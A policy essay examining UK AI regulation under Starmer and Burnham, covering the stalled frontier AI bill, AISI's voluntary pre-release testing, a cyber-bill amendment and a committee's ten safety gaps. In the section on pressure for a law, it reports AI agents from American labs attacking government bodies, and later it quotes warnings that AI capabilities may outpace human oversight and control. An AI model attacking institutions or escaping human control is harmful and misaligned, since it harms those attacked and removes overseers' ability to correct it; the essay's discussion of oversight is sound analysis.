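The count of 38 probably overstates the programme's progress, because it measures what ministers promised in their response, and some of those promises were modest. On most of the data recommendations, they had agreed only to "explore" how to act. The figures for the zones also include results that have yet to happen. In June 2026, Kendall still described the 15,000 jobs as "being created".

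Kendall said that industry partners had delivered 1.7 million AI courses by April. In the same week Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, said that 1.7 million workers had received the training. His figure would be correct only if no worker had taken more than one course.

Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, doubted from the start that the programme could do what Labour hoped. In a summary of their article for The Political Quarterly, *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, they accuse Labour of "techno-solutionism", treating political problems as if computers could solve them. Britain has only 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity, they write, and its electricity is expensive and its grid old. Much public data sits in outdated IT systems. AI companies, and the industries that use AI most,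 cluster in London and the South East, so growth from AI could widen regional gaps. They add that British governments have launched ambitious AI plans for almost a decade and struggled to carry them out.

The government has a partial reply to each of these points. It put most of the zones outside the South East, offered cheaper electricity to those in Scotland and the North East, and gave each zone £5 million to help local firms adopt AI. Bellon and colleagues also credit it with planning reforms and a much shorter queue for grid connections. But they find that Britain still has the highest electricity prices in the G7, and note that OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data-centre project, citing energy costs and the regulatory environment. This supports Critch and Luke's doubts, at least on energy. They criticise the plan's delivery and do not argue that it needed more safety rules.

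### Would rules have helped growth?

Others argue that regulation and growth go together. Bamber (2026), in *On ‘big tech’ good regulation helps good growth*, an article for the Labour news site LabourList, blames the government's slow progress on a fear of looking "anti-innovation" and losing investment. Bamber's best example is Google's response when Britain's competition regulator ordered it to give publishers control over the use of their work in its AI search features. Google stayed in the country and said it would test the new controls there before introducing them worldwide. But this was one very large company accepting one rule in a market it already served, and a laboratory deciding where to put its next office has more freedom to go elsewhere.

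Bellon and colleagues credit Britain with avoiding the compliance costs of the EU's AI Act, but conclude that unclear law discourages companies from adopting AI on a large scale. Companies are unsure who is liable when AI makes a mistake, what copyright law allows and what their own regulator expects. In one government-commissioned survey, nearly 60 per cent of respondents named regulation and policy as an obstacle, though it was never the top obstacle in surveys of businesses in general.

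That evidence supports clear rules for companies that use AI more than it supports the frontier AI bill, which would not have settled any of those questions. The case for the bill rests more on public trust. Kendall accepted that trust was "absolutely critical" to adoption, and said only one in ten young people expected society to share the benefits of AI fairly. Her remedies were assurance (including an £11 million fund), sandboxes, training, and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI.

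A hospital might want to buy an AI assistant that writes up doctors' notes, built by a small British company on an American frontier model. An assurance firm could check how accurately it records consultations, and the MHRA has a sandbox that covers such assistants. Both would give the hospital better reasons to trust the product, but they would not give anyone in Britain authority over the American developer if the underlying model had a dangerous fault. AISI would have looked for that fault only if the developer had cooperated. The government's measures can therefore build trust in particular products, but they do not address the problem that ministers of both parties had given as the reason to consider a law.

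### The binding rules Labour did make

Critics often call Labour's approach light-touch regulation, meaning that it relies on existing regulators and voluntary commitments instead of new binding rules on AI developers. That description fits the government's approach to frontier AI better than its record as a whole. For example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Labour had promised such a ban in its manifesto.

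Starmer took a much firmer tone on such harms than on frontier models. In his June 2026 speech, he said the government had confronted Elon Musk's company xAI over explicit AI images from its chatbot, Grok. He called on technology companies to stop children sending or receiving nude images on their phones, and said that if they chose not to, "we will change the law".

Part of the difference is that deepfakes already had identifiable victims, while the worst dangers of frontier AI were still forecasts. Deepfakes are also easier to legislate against. A court doesn't need to know how a model works to decide whether someone made an intimate image without consent, but a regulator has to understand a good deal about a frontier model to judge whether it is safe.

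## Has Burnham's government changed course?

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, succeeded Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in the summer of 2026. He inherited a two-year-old manifesto pledge on frontier AI, but no bill to carry it out. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Jonathan Reynolds is business secretary, and his department now also covers science and innovation. Powell is Labour's deputy leader and has made no known statement on AI regulation since 2023.

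The new government talks about the dangers of AI much more urgently than Starmer's did, and in October it proposed a legal power that could apply to foreign AI developers. But it still rejects a separate law on frontier AI.

### Narayan's case against a bill

Pressure for a law grew in September. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) mentions reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese also writes that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned because Coxon thought the companies were failing to act responsibly.

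The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". The committee took nearly the opposite view to Adam Leon Smith, who had argued in 2023 that the rules should fall on whoever puts a model to use. It said developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks.

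At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan still said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in the country.

Lawyers who spoke to Breese disagreed about the copyright point. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest test so far, the photo agency Getty's case against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence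 that any training had happened in Britain.

Buyers is right that a risk of being sued is different from a ban. The bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that, like a licence "to build", it leaves out models that companies train abroad and offer in Britain. Labour had also tried to remove both of his obstacles, through its spending on computing power and its original copyright plans.

### What ministers announced in October

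Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, though he added that the government would not "look to law alone". His written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), listed the measures.

| Measure | Kind | How far it had got |
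|---|---|---|
| AISI tests of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Voluntary access | Under way, after talks with the companies and the US government |
| Using frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software | Government programme | Extended, after pilots dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments |
| A plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm | Institution | "First steps" |
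| An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister | Institution | Leading the wider work |
| Ways to check developers' claims about how they build and run their systems | Research | Ministers would "explore" British expertise in hardware |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Possible legal power | Ministers were "considering" it |

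The government announced no new legal power over AI developers on the day, and its written statement promised no new money. The money came in the Budget, which added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Most of the list would help Britain withstand an attack or an accident. These measures are useful, and the software programme had already produced results, but they leave developers to govern their own conduct. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but nobody in the government had the power to enforce that advice.

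### A power inside the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government turned the possible legal power into a proposal by tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry will follow.

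In an opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thought the amendment went much further. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction them if they refused. The bill could cover these companies because of who their customers are. If an electricity company relied on an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

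Smith opposes the amendment and may have given it the broadest possible reading. If that reading is roughly right, the amendment was the first power over frontier developers that Labour had put before Parliament, and it was stronger in one respect than the duties Kyle outlined in 2023, because it could apply to companies that trained their models abroad. But it would be narrower than the promised frontier AI bill. It applies only if an essential service uses the model, and it grew out of concerns about cyber-attacks and loss of control, so it may do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

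Smith's main complaint was that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, because the government had introduced it at the last stage for substantive amendments. The criticism is fair, because ministers had been promising a public consultation on frontier AI since July 2024. The later consultation would answer it only in part, since Parliament would already have granted the power by then.

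Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Six days later, Downing Street was still saying the government "will pass" the bill.

### The committee's ten gaps

The most detailed case for going further came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Labour holds seven of its 11 seats, and Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs it. On 13 October the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned the companies. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

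Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
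5. Companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The eighth gap matters most for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A company can withdraw a chatbot it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

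The committee praised AISI but noted that it is not a regulator. It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also wanted ministers to explain how existing and new laws would work together, and suggested that these laws might need to include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Like Kendall before it, the committee argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, but it concluded that Britain needed rules for developers.

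Filling the second, fifth and seventh gaps would give Britain much of the licensing system Powell proposed. A regulator could examine a new model, demand evidence that it was safe and stop its deployment. Kyle's 2023 outline included no power to halt development or deployment. The fourth gap concerns an earlier stage, training, which Powell also seemed to have in mind when she referred to needing a licence "to build".

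A power to halt still differs from a licence in its default, because a company can go ahead until the regulator says no. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that behaves in ways its testers don't understand, and the regulator needs three months to form a view. A licence would keep the model off the market for those three months, while a power to halt would do so only if the regulator was willing to act before it was sure. A power to halt is less likely to delay the many models that turn out to be harmless, but it makes the regulator's job harder, because the regulator has to justify stopping a large company on incomplete evidence.

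### Burnham's warning

Burnham discussed the subject himself on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It stressed the uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

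In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on four principles:

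- People can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. The two overlap, especially on incidents and independent checks, but the report was mainly about laws that Britain could pass in the short and medium term, while Burnham was proposing to start an international conversation. At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Byrne then asked whether the laboratories would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were worried and had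 told him intervention was needed.

The case for an international agreement is strong, because it could cover American and Chinese developers whom Britain cannot easily regulate alone. But Britain would still need its own law, because a compact is a promise between governments, and Parliament would normally have to put its terms into legislation before they could bind companies in Britain. Burnham's timetable is also slow given his own warning. If the tipping point is as near as he suggested, Britain would be better off having the law drafted before the negotiations finish.

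### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

Reynolds gave the government's most direct argument against legislation on 6 December. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if a legal step meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought a legal duty to carry out independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and said no country could pass such a law alone, as Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

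Byrne is right about the legal principle. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. This need not matter if the rules apply to sale, as they do for medicines. But such rules give Britain little control over a model that a laboratory in California uses only internally, or over a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download for free.

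The best evidence on whether companies would accept the terms comes from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them (about 41) in the EU and 7 per cent (about 26) in the UK. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, the study attributed most of the regulatory delays to data-protection law, which Britain kept in similar form after leaving the EU, and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any.

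These figures give Reynolds some support. Regulation does delay models, and John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Euronews that policymakers in both places should take the risk seriously. But the delays affected a small minority of releases, and the EU's AI Act did not clearly add to them. Evidence on the Act is still thin, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. The EU also has more than six times Britain's population, so a company might accept rules there that it would not accept in Britain.

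How much leverage Britain has therefore depends on what it asks for. Leading companies have often voluntarily let AISI test their models. A law requiring them to keep doing so would add little to their costs, and few would give up a market of nearly 70 million people to avoid it. Requiring permission to start each training run would be a much bigger demand, and a company could more plausibly decide to leave the British market rather than comply.

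Reynolds's warning also covers two separate kinds of access. British businesses want to use models after release, while AISI wants to test them beforehand. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access. AISI recently found that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test. Without early access, it couldn't warn the government about such abilities before a model's release.

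But Britain had already come close to losing that access without passing any law. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites the Telegraph, the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and reversed that decision only in October.

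This episode weakens Reynolds's case by showing how insecure voluntary access is, but it also contains the best argument for his position. If Washington forbids an American company to show its model to AISI, and British law forbids the company to sell the model until AISI has seen it, British hospitals and banks could not use it, even to find weaknesses in their own software. Parliament could not make the White House cooperate, but it could reduce this danger by letting ministers waive the test, or accept American test results instead, when a foreign government blocks AISI's access.

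Reynolds's objection applies mainly to compulsory testing before release. It is much weaker against some of the committee's other proposals. The government could protect a whistleblower in a London office, or make a developer report an incident that disrupted a British hospital, without requiring anyone to hand over an unreleased model.

The government's amendment to the cyber bill is also hard to reconcile with what he said. If Smith's account is accurate, the amendment would let ministers require some foreign developers to test their models. Ministers tabled it a week after Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models again, so they presumably believed then that Britain could take at least some legal powers over these companies without being cut off.
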